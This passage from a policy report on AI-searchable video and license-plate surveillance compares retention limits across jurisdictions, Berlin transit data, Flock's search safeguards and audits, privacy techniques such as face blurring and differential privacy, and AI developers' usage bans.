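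| China | Yes (clear) | Yes if the software analyses gait (likely) | Face rules do not apply (clear) | Sensitive-data duties for tracking movements, but no need for consent |
| Illinois biometric law | Not a term in the Act | No (clear), unless the software scans the face (disputed) | Not a separate test | None, because police are exempt (clear) |

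## How long should footage and the records made from it be kept?

Operators can search only the footage and records they still have, so a deletion date limits every later search, whether or not a court would require a warrant for it or it would count as biometric under a privacy law. But software that analyses video also produces its own records, and a rule that covers only the video does not require operators to delete those records.

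### What remains when the video has gone

Suppose the railway station deletes its video after 30 days but keeps the index, which is far smaller. The index still holds an embedding and a caption for the man who put down a bag at the north gate, and perhaps an entry that links 40 of his sightings. A year later, an investigator could find him by description and trace his route from the gate to the south exit.

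| Record | What it can still reveal | What deleting it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Raw video | Everything in view | Overwriting the recording and any backups |
| Saved clips | Everything in the clip | Finding every download, email and case file with a copy |
| Embeddings | Where and when something like the description appeared | Removing the entries and often rebuilding the search structure, since some databases only mark entries as deleted at first |
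| Captions | Whatever the model wrote down | Deleting the text and any summary that repeats it |
| Person entries | Routines, companions, possibly a name | Removing old sightings and recalculating the entry |
| Alerts | That someone matched a description at a certain place and time | Deleting the notification from the system and from officers' phones |
| Search logs | Whom officers looked for, and why | Waiting until auditors no longer need them |
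| Trained models | Usually little about any one person | Training again without the footage |

Person entries need the most careful rule because an entry built from many sightings has no obvious date. If each new sighting restarts a 30-day limit, a tourist's entry expires 30 days after the last sighting, but a daily commuter's entry, which reveals a routine, never expires. It is safer to give each sighting its own expiry date and recalculate the entry without that sighting once it expires. Systems that store only a running average, as MEMO does, can't subtract an old sighting, though in MEMO the sighting's influence fades within seconds.

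Search logs are the main exception to early deletion because auditors use them to catch officers who misuse a system. But the logs also contain the plates and descriptions of the people officers searched for. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026), a new law on license plate readers, handles this conflict well. Agencies must keep logs for two years but may use the search terms in them only for auditing, so detectives may not use those terms in investigations.

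Deleting a picture does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it. In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Flock's chief executive, Langley (2026), writes that the company retrains its plate-reading models every week. If Flock trained from scratch each time and left out expired pictures, the current model would stop depending on them within days. Langley doesn't say whether it does. A picture's lasting effect on the model matters less than the other items, because a plate-reading model can't be used to look up where a car was on a given day.

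### From three minutes to three years

European data protection law lets operators keep personal data only as long as the purpose requires, but sets no fixed number of days. This limit covers video, embeddings and captions if somebody can link them to a person. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary *Video devices & data protection* (2026), people usually discover damage within a day or two, so a few days of storage is often enough. Under the Board's full guidelines, operators need a stronger justification the longer they store footage, especially beyond 72 hours. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, accepts eight days in principle and 30 in exceptional cases (*Principle of storage limitation*).

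China instead requires operators to keep footage for at least 30 days, under Article 17 of its 2025 video regulation, which Backer (2025) reproduces in *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System*. Operators must then delete footage that has served its purpose, but the article sets no maximum period. The minimum applies to main roads, stations, schools, hospitals and other listed places, so a Chinese station that followed Luxembourg's advice would break the law. Article 9 exempts operators in other places from the minimum.

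The best-known American limits cover plate records, not video. The shortest is in New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated*, which gives police three minutes to check a plate against their lists and destroy the record beyond recovery. They may keep the record longer only in certain cases, such as when an alarm leads to an arrest or identifies a missing person's vehicle. The section is due to expire on 1 January 2027. *House Bill 1059* (2026) would keep it in force, and a House committee scheduled a session on the bill for March. Even if the section expires, police might not be able to keep more records, because New Hampshire also bans government surveillance of public roads unless a statute authorises it or another exception applies.

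Other states allow far longer retention. Washington's limit is 21 days. The limit is 90 days in Tennessee, according to the law reproduced in Pocket Law's *Automated License Plate Recognition System*, and in North Carolina, according to North Carolina General Assembly's *Article 3D*. New Jersey's attorney general lets police keep plate data for up to three years. Arkansas gives private operators 60 days, according to Virginia Mercury's *Virginia is 1 of just 3 states that passed license plate reader* (2025). California's legislature also chose 60 days for plates that match no police list, but the governor vetoed the bill, which is described in California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 274* (2025).

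In August 2026 Flock cut its default retention period for plate data from 30 days to seven. Langley writes that existing customers will keep their current periods, and Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* (2026) confirms that the new default applies only to new law enforcement customers. Langley's announcement does not shorten the period for video. Before Flock's change, Austin was already keeping plate data for seven days, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Emails Reveal Improper Use by APD of License Plate Reader Program*, and San Jose had approved a cut from a year to 30 days, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions*.

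The table applies some of these periods to a person who passes one camera twice a day, on foot or by car, and to someone who makes a weekly visit.

| Period | Where it applies | Covers | Sightings of the daily passer-by | Times the weekly visit appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | New Hampshire police | Plates | 1 at most | 1 at most |
| 48 hours | Berlin's public transport, as of early 2025 | Video | 4 | 1 at most |
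| 3 days | European guidance, without special justification | Video | 6 | 1 at most |
| 7 days | Flock's default for new police customers | Plates | 14 | 1 |
| 21 days | Washington State | Plates | 42 | 3 |
| 30 days | China's minimum | Video | 60 | 4 or 5 |
| 90 days | Tennessee, North Carolina | Plates | 180 | 12 or 13 |
| 3 years | New Jersey | Plates | About 2,190 | About 156 |

Six sightings in three days are enough to show that someone passes every morning and evening, but not what they do on a typical Thursday. A full week covers every day of the week once, which is already revealing. The woman on the hypothetical street went to the dialysis clinic on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays, so any seven days of footage would include three visits. A seven-day limit protects less frequent habits much better. It takes two weeks to see a weekly visit twice and begin to distinguish it from a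 single errand, and a monthly support group would hardly ever stand out in less than two months.

Investigators lose the same information. With seven days of data, the earlier search for cars that stopped outside a warehouse on at least four nights in a month would return only cars that stopped there on at least four of the last seven nights, so it would miss a burglar who stopped there once a week.

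All these counts assume that the software links every sighting. Plate readers come close. For people on foot, the top match on outdoor footage was right only about half the time, so a record built from 60 sightings would have more gaps and probably include some sightings of other people. But an operator could run a pattern search every week and file the results. After a year, the 52 reports would add up to a long history, though none covered more than seven days.

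### How old is footage when investigators ask for it?

The best figures on video come from Berlin's transport operator, BVG, which until 2012 had to delete recordings after 24 hours, and from then on after 48 hours. Two members of the city's parliament obtained the number of police requests that came too late (Seelig, 2012, *Was bringt die Erhöhung der Speicherfrist von Videoaufnahmen wirklich?*; Trapp, 2015, *Aufklärung von Straftaten mit Hilfe der Videoüberwachung im öffentlichen Personennahverkehr*).

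| Year | Limit | Police requests | Too late | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 24 hours | 2,907 | 64 | 2.2% |
| 2011 | 24 hours | 3,873 | 207 | 5.3% |
| 2014 | 48 hours | 3,045 | 48 | 1.6% |
| First half of 2015 | 48 hours | 2,312 | 17 | 0.7% |

BVG counted about twice as many requests in 2014 as the police did, which would halve that year's share. Doubling the limit may not explain much of the improvement either. Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Kann der Senat keine Zahlen zur Video-Speicherfrist nennen* quotes a city government statement that only 15 requests in 2010 failed because BVG had deleted the footage before 48 hours were up. The other 49 failed requests apparently came after 48 hours. The government later said it kept no statistics on this, so the breakdown is uncertain.

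These shares are also too low, because officers who know that footage has gone don't ask for it. According to another parliamentary question, *Queerfeindliche Hasskriminalität und Videoüberwachung im ÖPNV* (Lederer and Schrader, 2025), almost a tenth of the offences connected with public transport that people reported in 2023 and the first half of 2024 came to police attention between 48 and 96 hours after they happened. That figure overstates the benefit of a 96-hour limit, since video would not have helped in every case. The share of cases that would benefit from the two extra days is probably between the share of failed requests, around 1%, and the share of late reports, almost 10%.

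While Berlin was considering doubling the limit to 96 hours, its data protection commissioner (BlnBDI) asked the police and BVG for better numbers and learned that neither kept any. The commissioner concluded in the *Jahresbericht 2024* that they had not shown a need for the longer limit. In several of the police's examples, the crime had happened elsewhere and the video was useful only for showing what the suspect did before or after. This objection is more legal than practical. A detective would still want the footage, but BVG may film to deter offences and keep order on its own premises, and solving crimes elsewhere is not its job.

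Evidence on plate readers is newer and more contradictory. Langley defends the seven-day default by saying that officers carry out over 90% of searches "without a full plate" within a week. That figure excludes searches for a known plate, which a detective would use to trace a suspect's car back through the month. ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026) quotes Flock giving roughly the same figure for "all searches", which is a much stronger claim.

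By contrast, police in Fort Collins, Colorado, made many of their Flock searches weeks into a case. The city's *Flock Retention and Data Sharing* (2026) reports that, in a month of searches the police reviewed, 51% took place in the first seven days of a case, 6% on days 8 to 14, 3% on days 15 to 21 and 38.7% on days 22 to 30. The police attribute the late searches to detectives, who often work on crimes that happened days or weeks earlier.

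If police only searched for pictures as old as the case they were investigating, a 21-day limit would block 39% of Fort Collins's searches, and a seven-day limit would block only another 9%. But a detective 25 days into a case may want to know where a car was yesterday. The figures cover one month in one city, and they can't measure demand for pictures older than 30 days because there were none to search. A more useful study would record the age of each picture used as evidence, because a search that finds nothing doesn't justify keeping data longer.

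### Who loses when footage disappears early?

The Berlin government believes that people who suffer anti-queer violence on public transport often report it only after several days, and that many don't know about the cameras or the 48-hour limit. It spent about €275,000 on a campaign to tell them. Such delays are a good argument for keeping footage longer than 48 hours, though not for keeping it very long.

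Early deletion can also harm people whom the police wrongly accuse. Officers can save an incriminating clip on the day of the crime, but a suspect may learn only three weeks later that a camera across town could have confirmed an alibi. A short limit therefore favours whoever asks first, usually the police. European law gives people a right to a copy of footage of themselves, but an operator that deletes everything after two days only has to tell later applicants that the footage is gone. The Fort Collins police point out that a warrant can't bring back deleted data, and the same is true of a defence lawyer's subpoena.

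Complaints about the police can take longer still. London's Metropolitan Police keeps video from its custody suites for 366 days. A British schedule for prisons, *Retention of CCTV Footage*, recommends keeping footage for 30 days in general, but for six years for deaths in custody and incidents in which staff used force. These periods make sense where the authority controls the people and the cameras, and the recording may be a prisoner's only independent evidence. They are a weak precedent for streets, where a year of video would mostly show people who have no dispute with anyone.

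The main argument for shorter storage is that longer storage almost exclusively affects people who have given no cause for it. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Kamp (2025), made this objection when the city planned to let police keep video of public places for a month. She added that the government had not explained why the usual maximum of 48 hours was too short. Shorter storage also limits the damage from a leak. Anyone who found Flock's unsecured cameras could download 30 days of recordings, and a 48-hour limit would have reduced that to two days.

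However, a short retention limit does little to stop someone who searches repeatedly. The police chief in Georgia who looked up his former girlfriend and her daughter about 600 times could have followed them even with a one-day archive. Stopping him would have required controls on who may search, which the next section covers.

### Saving the evidence without saving everything

Preserving footage of specific incidents would meet most of the arguments for longer storage with little loss of privacy. Saving ten minutes from three cameras around the station's north gate means keeping 30 camera-minutes, while keeping all the video from a hundred cameras for 30 days means keeping 4.3 million. This is fair only if victims and defence lawyers can request preservation as easily as detectives can. A victim who isn't ready to go to the police could then ask BVG to preserve the recording from one carriage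 and decide later whether to report the incident. But somebody has to know about the incident before the footage is deleted, so preservation works better with a storage limit of one or two weeks than with 48 hours.

Flock's new Evidence Mode preserves data, and how much it preserves depends on what triggers it. Langley describes detectives saving "specific ALPR data" for an active investigation. The ACLU quotes another Flock statement, which says the system preserves data when a search is tied to a case number. Flock will also require case codes for all police searches by the end of 2026, except in emergencies. If entering a code were enough to preserve the results, the results of every non-emergency search would be exempt from the seven-day rule. A search for a silver hatchback might return 1,000 cars, and the system would keep the records of all of them even if only one mattered to the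 case. An officer should have to select the relevant pictures, and the rest should expire on time.

Tiered deletion gives different records different deadlines. Washington's law sets them by purpose, allowing 30 days for traffic studies and six months for checks on commercial vehicles. An operator could also set them by type of record, deleting the index after a few days and the video after a few weeks. Once the index was gone, staff could still watch a particular camera at a particular time, but not search the whole station for a green coat. NVIDIA's software already works roughly this way by default. The protection is limited, because whoever has the video can index it again. At the price Willison calculated for describing photographs, describing one frame a second from a hundred cameras for 30 days would cost about $6,400. A rule that deletes the index first therefore also has to restrict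 re-indexing.

It is much harder to justify keeping the index longer than the video needed to check it. Giving derived records the same deadline as the video, or an earlier one, prevents this, and wording for such a rule already exists for plate readers. Tennessee's limit covers data "captured by or derived from" them, and LAPPA's *Model Automatic License Plate Recognition System Act* (2026), a template for state legislatures, uses the same phrase. Washington goes further by applying its 21-day limit on plate-reader data to dashboard and body-camera recordings once an agency makes them searchable by person or vehicle in order to track someone. But the clause doesn't mention fixed video cameras, so it may not cover the systems that make searching for pedestrians easiest.

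A retention deadline works only if the data is actually deleted. In May 2026 the Berlin commissioner reprimanded BVG for not checking that a contractor had deleted data (BlnBDI, *Nach Datenschutzvorfall im April 2025*, 2026). The case was not about video, but most camera operators also rely on contractors. Washington requires each agency to audit its own deletions every year, while New Hampshire lets the attorney general inspect the servers. New Hampshire's check is stronger because the inspector has no reason to overlook a failure.

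An inspector could pick 300 records that should have expired and try to retrieve them. If 1% of expired records had survived, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The inspector could also test the index by walking past a camera with a violin case, confirming the next day that a search finds it, and repeating the search after the deadline. Neither test would find a clip that an officer had emailed to another department. Washington requires every export to be logged, so an inspector there could at least use the log to see where to ask.

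## Which limits on searches and alerts are proposed, and do they work?

Deletion limits how far back an officer can search. Other controls limit who may search the remaining footage, for what, and what may happen next. Some apply before a search runs, but police departments rely most on logs and audits, which apply after the officer has the results. Flock's safeguards are the best example, because the company has described them publicly and logs show how officers have got around some of them.

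### A vote before the cameras go up

Local surveillance ordinances make city departments seek approval before they use a new technology. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes the procedure in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a department publishes a report on the proposed uses and effects, and the city council discusses it at a public meeting before approving or rejecting the proposal. At least 15 jurisdictions had such laws by 2021, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a civil rights group. The group found real gains in transparency in some of them, but minimal compliance by New York's police.

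Surveillance laws can go unfollowed when nobody has the job of enforcing them, as happened in San Francisco. The city's 2019 ordinance gave departments until the end of that year to propose a policy for every surveillance technology they already used. The San Francisco Controller's Office report *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025) found that 31 of those technologies still had no approved policy, 22 of them in the police department. One full-time employee administered the ordinance, and a device that counts park visitors went through the same process as a drone capable of face recognition. San Jose had four full-time staff and one part-timer, and it requires council votes only for high-risk uses.

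Exemptions are a bigger problem for searchable video. In March 2024 San Francisco's voters exempted fixed public cameras from the police department's approval process, so the police chief alone can now authorise them. Police can also try a new technology for a year without a policy, then keep using it until the city's elected supervisors decide. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) describes Oakland's ordinance as one of the strongest in the country, but the ordinance's organisers immediately recognised its exception for urgent circumstances as a loophole.

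A council's vote also gives it less control if the product changes afterwards or the city can't easily leave the contract. A software update may turn approved license plate readers into video cameras. Stanley warns that Flock's new contract makes it harder for a city to leave, even when its council votes against the system or refuses to fund it, as nearly 50 cities had done in a year. An ordinance would work better if it required a new vote for each new function, such as searching for people by description, and if the city's contract let it leave when the council voted no.

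### Permission for each search

Courts are still deciding when the Constitution requires a warrant, but a legislature can require one anyway. The Institute for Justice (2026) called Flock's August 2026 changes "window dressing", partly because none involves a warrant. The advantage of a warrant over any control inside a police department is that an outsider examines the evidence before the search runs. For example, an officer who wanted to track a former girlfriend would have to make up a crime and swear to it before a judge.

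Judges could not handle warrant requests for the present number of searches. The firm's lawsuit against Norfolk uncovered 230,000 searches in two years, or about 315 a day. Reviewing each request for five minutes would take 26 hours of judges' time a day. Officers would drop many searches if they needed a warrant, which is partly the purpose of requiring one, but some searches are urgent. A workable compromise might require a warrant to assemble several days of one person's movements and a supervisor's approval to search the hour around a reported crime.

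Supervisors can approve requests faster than judges but are much less independent. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026) reports that the police chief administers the Flock system in some towns, and that some chiefs have lost their jobs or faced charges over misuse. Standing alerts also need an expiry date, because otherwise a single approval covers every future match.

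### Giving a reason

Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies* allows police to search plate reader data only for listed purposes, such as investigating a reasonably suspected crime or finding a missing person. The law also requires officers to enter the purpose and the associated call or case number before the system returns results. But WHRO's *Virginia police search vehicle surveillance data 24/7. ‘Why?’ isn’t always clear* (2026) reports that the entries vary widely and that critics say the law has made police use of plate readers less transparent.

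The reason entered for a search can be of little use to an auditor, as the Norfolk records show. The Institute for Justice found that "cj", "stolen" and "inv" were the reasons given for nearly a third of the 230,000 searches. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

Requiring officers to type a reason for each search does not stop anyone who is willing to lie. Flock began blocking impermissible reasons in 2025, but officers discovered that they could still run a search by entering "investigation" or even "hehehe", according to the ACLU. Flock later replaced the text box with a menu of acceptable reasons, which made false answers look more plausible.

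Case numbers are better because somebody can check them. A computer could compare each number with the department's records to see whether the case exists, whether the officer works on it, and whether the plate or description appears in the file. Langley says that once Flock requires case numbers, it will flag every emergency search made without one for an administrator to review. His announcement doesn't include automatic comparison with case files. Without that check, an officer could search for an ex-wife by entering the number of a colleague's burglary case.

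### Blocked words

Flock filters searches by the officer's stated reason and by the description of the person or vehicle. According to Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025), if the reason is connected with immigration enforcement or reproductive care, the search skips every network that has the reason filter on. Agencies choose whether to turn this filter on, except in states whose laws clearly forbid such searches, where Flock applies it automatically.

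The second filter applies to FreeForm. According to *Understanding Flock's Testing and Development Program* (Thomas, 2026), searches for slurs, sexual innuendo and people's names return no results. If a description might touch on free speech, religion or assembly, the software warns the officer that a superior will review the search if it goes ahead. But the post also says that searches for "Star of David" or a cross on a bumper sticker should return nothing, so it is unclear whether the software blocks searches for religious symbols or only warns officers about them. TechRadar also reports blocks on terms for race, ethnicity and religion. The searches by race that 404 Media found may have predated these blocks or got past them.

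Blocking words stops the crudest requests and may make an officer reconsider, but it cannot detect the purpose of a search. On the hypothetical street with the mosque, a search for "people entering the green door", limited to Friday lunchtime, would list worshippers without using any religious words. A filter that compared embeddings instead of words would catch more paraphrases, but also more legitimate searches, such as one for a missing girl in a headscarf. For ambiguous descriptions, a warning followed by a supervisor's review is therefore more sensible than a block, provided that the supervisor actually reviews the searches.

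Flock's accounts of what happens to a blocked search are hard to reconcile. According to Flock Safety's post, the reason filter does not "process, store, or log any prohibited queries", while Thomas writes that the system permanently logs every search. Perhaps Flock does not count a blocked attempt as a search. If so, leaving it out of the log is a mistake, because when an officer types "immigration", gets no results and tries again with "investigation", the first attempt is the best evidence that the second reason is false.

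### Fewer cameras, shorter periods

Narrowing a search protects bystanders even when the officer is honest. In the earlier example, a vague description matched one person in 500, or about 100 of a station's 50,000 daily passengers. If passengers arrive evenly over 18 hours, a search limited to the right half hour covers about 1,400 people and returns about three matches.

Software can enforce such limits more reliably than a policy can. In California, Flock Safety says it turned off national searches and made it impossible for agencies there to share data with out-of-state or federal agencies. Virginia's law also forbids that sharing, but Carscoops reports that a state commission found 20 agencies, 13% of respondents, had given out-of-state police continuous access, and nine had given it to federal agencies. However, a company can usually turn a disabled function back on, so a city needs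 to check the setting regularly.

Flock's new offence filter will let a city share its cameras for investigations of stolen vehicles or violent crime but not for immigration enforcement. This usefully limits honest agencies, but it relies on the officer to name the real offence, so it has the same weakness as the reason box. Tight limits on area and time also do little against a stalker, who already knows where the victim lives.

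### Checking the match and telling the person

Langley describes an alert as "a lead, not a conclusion" and says an officer must visually confirm the plate before acting. This check catches a misread plate but not a mistake in the list of wanted vehicles, such as the one in the Brookfield stop. It is even weaker when the alert is for a person, because an officer can confirm that a man is wearing a green jacket but not that he is the man the witness saw.

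*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues that people often cannot do the checking these policies expect, and that their presence can make a faulty system look acceptable. *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, also warns that investigators tend to defer to computers, and advises "trust, but verify". It cites a Tennessee woman who spent five months in jail after a false face match linked her to fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

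Verification should therefore require independent evidence, such as a phone record or a witness, before police stop or arrest anyone. A department can also test its alerts before officers see them. R Street describes a silent trial in Edmonton, Canada, in which body cameras compared faces with a watchlist of about 7,000 people. Officers received no alerts, and investigators reviewed the footage afterwards. A similar trial of description alerts would let a department count false alarms without stopping innocent people. However, Edmonton's trial still scanned the public, and critics said it started without enough debate.

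People rarely learn that police have searched for them. US wiretap law offers a model. It generally requires that people named in an order be notified within 90 days after the tap ends, unless a judge postpones the notice. If an office outside the police department sent a similar letter to the registered owner of a car that police had searched for, it could expose an officer whose stalking colleagues had missed. The letter would have to wait until any active investigation ended.

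Individual notice would not work for most pedestrians. The police would have to identify everyone in a set of 50 clips before writing to them, which would be a greater intrusion than the search. Public statistics are a more realistic form of notice. More than 1,500 of the about 7,000 agencies that use Flock publish a Flock page with their policy, sharing partners and search activity.

### Do logs prevent misuse?

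Flock presents its search records as its main safeguard. Its software kept these records throughout the period when officers used it to follow partners and former partners. The records clearly did not deter those officers, but they may have deterred others, who would not appear in a list of offenders. The records have been more useful for exposing misuse, though who exposed it varied a great deal. The cases below come from the Institute for Justice's list and, for Bibb County, Kantra (2026).

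| Place | Alleged or confirmed misuse | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|
| Bibb County, Georgia | Three deputies tracked people they had relationships with | Flock's automated review, according to the sheriff |
| Habersham County, Georgia | Two deputies each tracked a partner | Internal audits |
| Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | A deputy searched for a former fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years | A reporter's inquiry |
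| Itasca, Illinois | An officer committed an unspecified violation | A news organisation's request for records |
| New Bedford, Massachusetts | An officer stalked a former girlfriend | The former girlfriend's request for a protection order |
| Pflugerville, Texas | Hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access | A resident's request for records |

In May 2026, a Flock spokesperson put the national total at fewer than 15 cases, according to FOX6 News' *Milwaukee police audit shows Flock camera uses, possible misuse* (2026). Within months, journalists and the Institute for Justice had listed many times as many, including searches that were years old.

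Some audits are too small to find much. In Lincoln, California, Goin (2026), in *Biannual Flock Audit*, checked 15 randomly chosen searches. All had a legitimate purpose, though two lacked a case or incident number. If 1% of a department's searches were improper, a sample of 15 would include at least one with a probability of only

1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%,

and the auditor would still have to recognise it. Looking for unusual patterns is far more efficient. A simple count would have picked out the officer in Deer Park, Texas, who searched for one plate 165 times.

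Flock's Audit Assistance, the feature that led to the firings in Albany, Georgia, does this kind of check. It looks for signs such as repeated searches for one plate, bursts of searches in the middle of the night, or the same plate under several case numbers. About a third of agencies had turned it on by August, and Flock will require it for all police customers by the end of the year. Flock keeps the exact criteria secret so that officers can't avoid them. Withholding them from the public is reasonable, but it makes independent testing more important, and the ACLU says there has been none. If the tool had caught 50 offenders, it would have missed about three if it catches 95% of offenders, or 950 if it catches 5%.

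To test the tool, an evaluator could have trusted staff run suspicious-looking searches for their own cars and count how many it flagged. Flock could also test whether the tool deters misuse, because agencies have adopted it at different times. If repeated searches for one plate fell at each agency soon after it adopted the tool, but not at agencies that hadn't yet adopted it, that would be good evidence of deterrence.

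An automatic lockout could stop misuse in progress. Langley announced that Flock would lock out officers whose searches met its criteria for abnormal behaviour until an administrator had reviewed them, but The Philadelphia Inquirer described this as a change the company was still considering. A lockout would not stop an officer who searches once for a bad reason, because one search looks normal.

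Outsiders have noticed things that police departments missed. EFF found hundreds of searches that used "roma" or an anti-Roma slur, many with no mention of a suspected crime. Apparently none of the thousands of agencies whose systems were searched had objected. In Virginia, logs obtained by journalists first indicated how often police searched the state's cameras for immigration purposes. Those logs left out plates and vehicle types, according to WMRA (2025), so a city can publish enough for outsiders to check without exposing the people searched for. This care is necessary because ordinary search engines have displayed officers' reasons for searches and some of the plates, as 404 Media's *Flock Leaked Cops’ License Plate Searches via DuckDuckGo, Bing* describes.

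Even a complete search log is useful only if someone has time to review it. WYSU's *Columbus police says it will stop using Flock technology if asked* (2026) reports an audit that found more than 15,000 apparently immigration-related searches among almost 20 million. That is fewer than one in a thousand, so a small random sample would nearly always miss them.

### From company settings to law

Security Management's *Clocking Flock* points out that many of the August changes depend on customers to enforce them. Langley said in an interview quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer that he had hoped lawmakers would make the optional safeguards mandatory, and acted when they did not. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project welcomed the changes but called it "completely backward" to rely on one company for protections that should be standard everywhere.

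States have begun to set limits, mostly on plate readers. Virginia regulates the purposes they can be used for and their audit trails, and Washington's 2026 law requires logs and yearly audits. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2025. The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2024, but it died in the Senate. In the ACLU paper *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police*, Stanley and Yu (2026) argue that Congress or the states should pass it or something similar. The act would restrict police use of personal data bought from brokers, which would make it harder to attach a name and relatives to a plate, but cities could still search their own cameras.

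Laws that cover only plate readers leave a large gap, because police can still search video for the driver after the driver leaves the car. Virginia's results suggest that a ban on sharing needs regular inspection and a penalty. Twenty agencies admitted to a state commission that they had broken the ban, so they either did not know about it or did not expect consequences.

### When a company holds the police's data

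Controls on officers do not apply to the vendor's staff. Stanley and Yu worry that a company could use police data against critics, competitors or unions, or alter evidence. They give historical parallels but no case of a current police vendor doing either. They also object, more practically, that a customer would probably never find out, because the company that holds the data also runs the software that records access to it.

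The clearest example of employee access comes from Dunwoody, Georgia, where a resident obtained records indicating that Flock employees regularly watched live cameras, including some in the pool and gymnastics area of a Jewish community centre. Thomas replies that the city had explicitly agreed to be a testing partner and that an employee had viewed the camera in question once, during a routine demonstration. Flock has since told employees to use more public places, such as shop car parks. Both accounts can be true, since the city's permission does not show that the people using the pool had agreed.

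Stanley and Yu recommend end-to-end encryption. The police department would encrypt video before uploading it and keep the only key, so the vendor could not open the files. Amazon now holds the keys to data that Flock stores on Amazon's servers, and the FBI's security standards permit this. A vendor can't run a free-text search on video it can't decrypt, so the department would have to run the search software on its own computers, which would be expensive for a small force with many cameras. Encryption also would not stop a police chief from misusing the key.

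Relying on one company also makes outside checks harder. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board accepts that using a single vendor has operational benefits, but warns that it weakens a city's ability to negotiate privacy protections and conduct independent audits. IPVM, a firm that tests security products, can't simply buy a Flock camera and examine it, because the device works only through Flock's cloud service. Lawfare urges cities to stop vendors from using nondisclosure agreements to shield their technology from scrutiny.

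### Limits built into the video

Some technical measures remove information, so nobody has to be trusted not to look for it. Each measure protects against particular people and uses.

**Processing on the camera.** A camera with its own processor can analyse each frame, send out a result such as "person on the ground", and delete the picture. Hackers, vendor employees and police then have no video archive to search. This protection depends on what the camera sends out. If it sends an embedding for every passer-by, the operator can still build a searchable index without storing any video. On-camera processing also does not restrict standing alerts, which need no archive, and a remote update can change what the camera looks for.

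Software can **blur faces or whole bodies by default** and keep an encrypted original that staff can unlock only with permission. Only software could do this at scale. R Street reports that manual redaction cost Spokane's police $8.36 per minute of footage. At that rate, redacting one day of footage from one camera would cost about $12,000.

Blurring faces protects people from a guard who watches them out of boredom or from a leaked clip. It is less effective against searches for clothes, companions or routines, and useless against any search if the system builds its index from the original video. It also has to work on nearly every frame. If the software misses 1% of faces, a man who faces a 25-frame-per-second camera for 40 seconds appears unblurred in about ten frames, and one may be enough to identify him.

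**Noisy answers.** Privid, a system that Cangialosi and colleagues published in 2022, lets an analyst ask for totals, such as how many people passed a camera, without seeing the video. It uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the answer is almost as likely whether or not any one person was there. Formally, for two videos V and V′ that differ only in one protected person's appearances, and any set of possible answers S:

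P(answer to V is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(answer to V′ is in S)

A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. At ε = 1, one person's presence can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most 2.7.

Applying this to video is difficult because software would have to find every person in order to protect them, and it misses some. Privid avoids the problem by protecting anything that is visible for a limited time. The camera's owner chooses a maximum number of appearances, K, and a maximum length for each, ρ. Privid cuts the video into chunks of c seconds, runs the analyst's program on each chunk separately, and caps the number, m, that the program can add to the total from one chunk. One person can then change the total by at most

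Δ = K × m × (1 + ⌈ρ/c⌉),

where ⌈ρ/c⌉ is ρ/c rounded up. The extra 1 is there because an appearance can begin partway through a chunk. Privid adds noise of typical size Δ/ε.

If the owner protects two appearances a day of up to 40 seconds each, and the program reports at most three new people per 10-second chunk, then Δ is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, since each appearance can overlap five chunks. At ε = 1, the noise is below 90 in 95% of answers. For a daily total of 4,000 passers-by, that is an error of about 2%, which is small enough for planning a pavement. In Cangialosi and colleagues' own tests, Privid's answers were 79% to 99% as accurate as those without privacy protection.

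The same noise makes it impossible to find one man. If an analyst asks whether he was at the gate at 14:32, the true answer is zero or one, and an error of 30 would hide it. Each question also uses up part of a fixed privacy budget, because an analyst who could repeat a question indefinitely could average out the noise.

Queries over several days of footage need a higher K. A commuter who passes twice a day appears 14 times in a week. If the owner leaves K at 2 for a weekly total, the commuter's effective ε rises from 1 to 7 and the factor of 2.7 becomes about 1,100, leaving hardly any protection. Raising K to 14 restores the guarantee. The noise grows sevenfold, but so does the weekly total, so the error stays at about 2%.

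Privid therefore suits traffic counts and shop statistics but is useless for detective work. It also protects people only from the analyst, because the camera's owner still has the original video and can search it by other means.

### What AI developers forbid

The companies that make the models can also set limits. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies ban face databases built without consent and real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement. Anthropic's September 2025 policy bans using its models to track someone's physical location without consent, and names face recognition and predictive policing as examples. Google's generative AI policy bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent.

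These rules differ in how well they cover searches by description. OpenAI's ban on biometric identification uses nearly the same term as the EU's AI Act, so a typed search for a green jacket probably falls outside it, though the company also forbids monitoring and profiling people without authorisation. A rule about tracking a person's location applies however the software recognises them. The main weakness is enforcement, because although a developer may be able to detect forbidden use of its own service, it can't see what a police department does on its own computers with an open model, such as the small Qwen model in the VESSI test.

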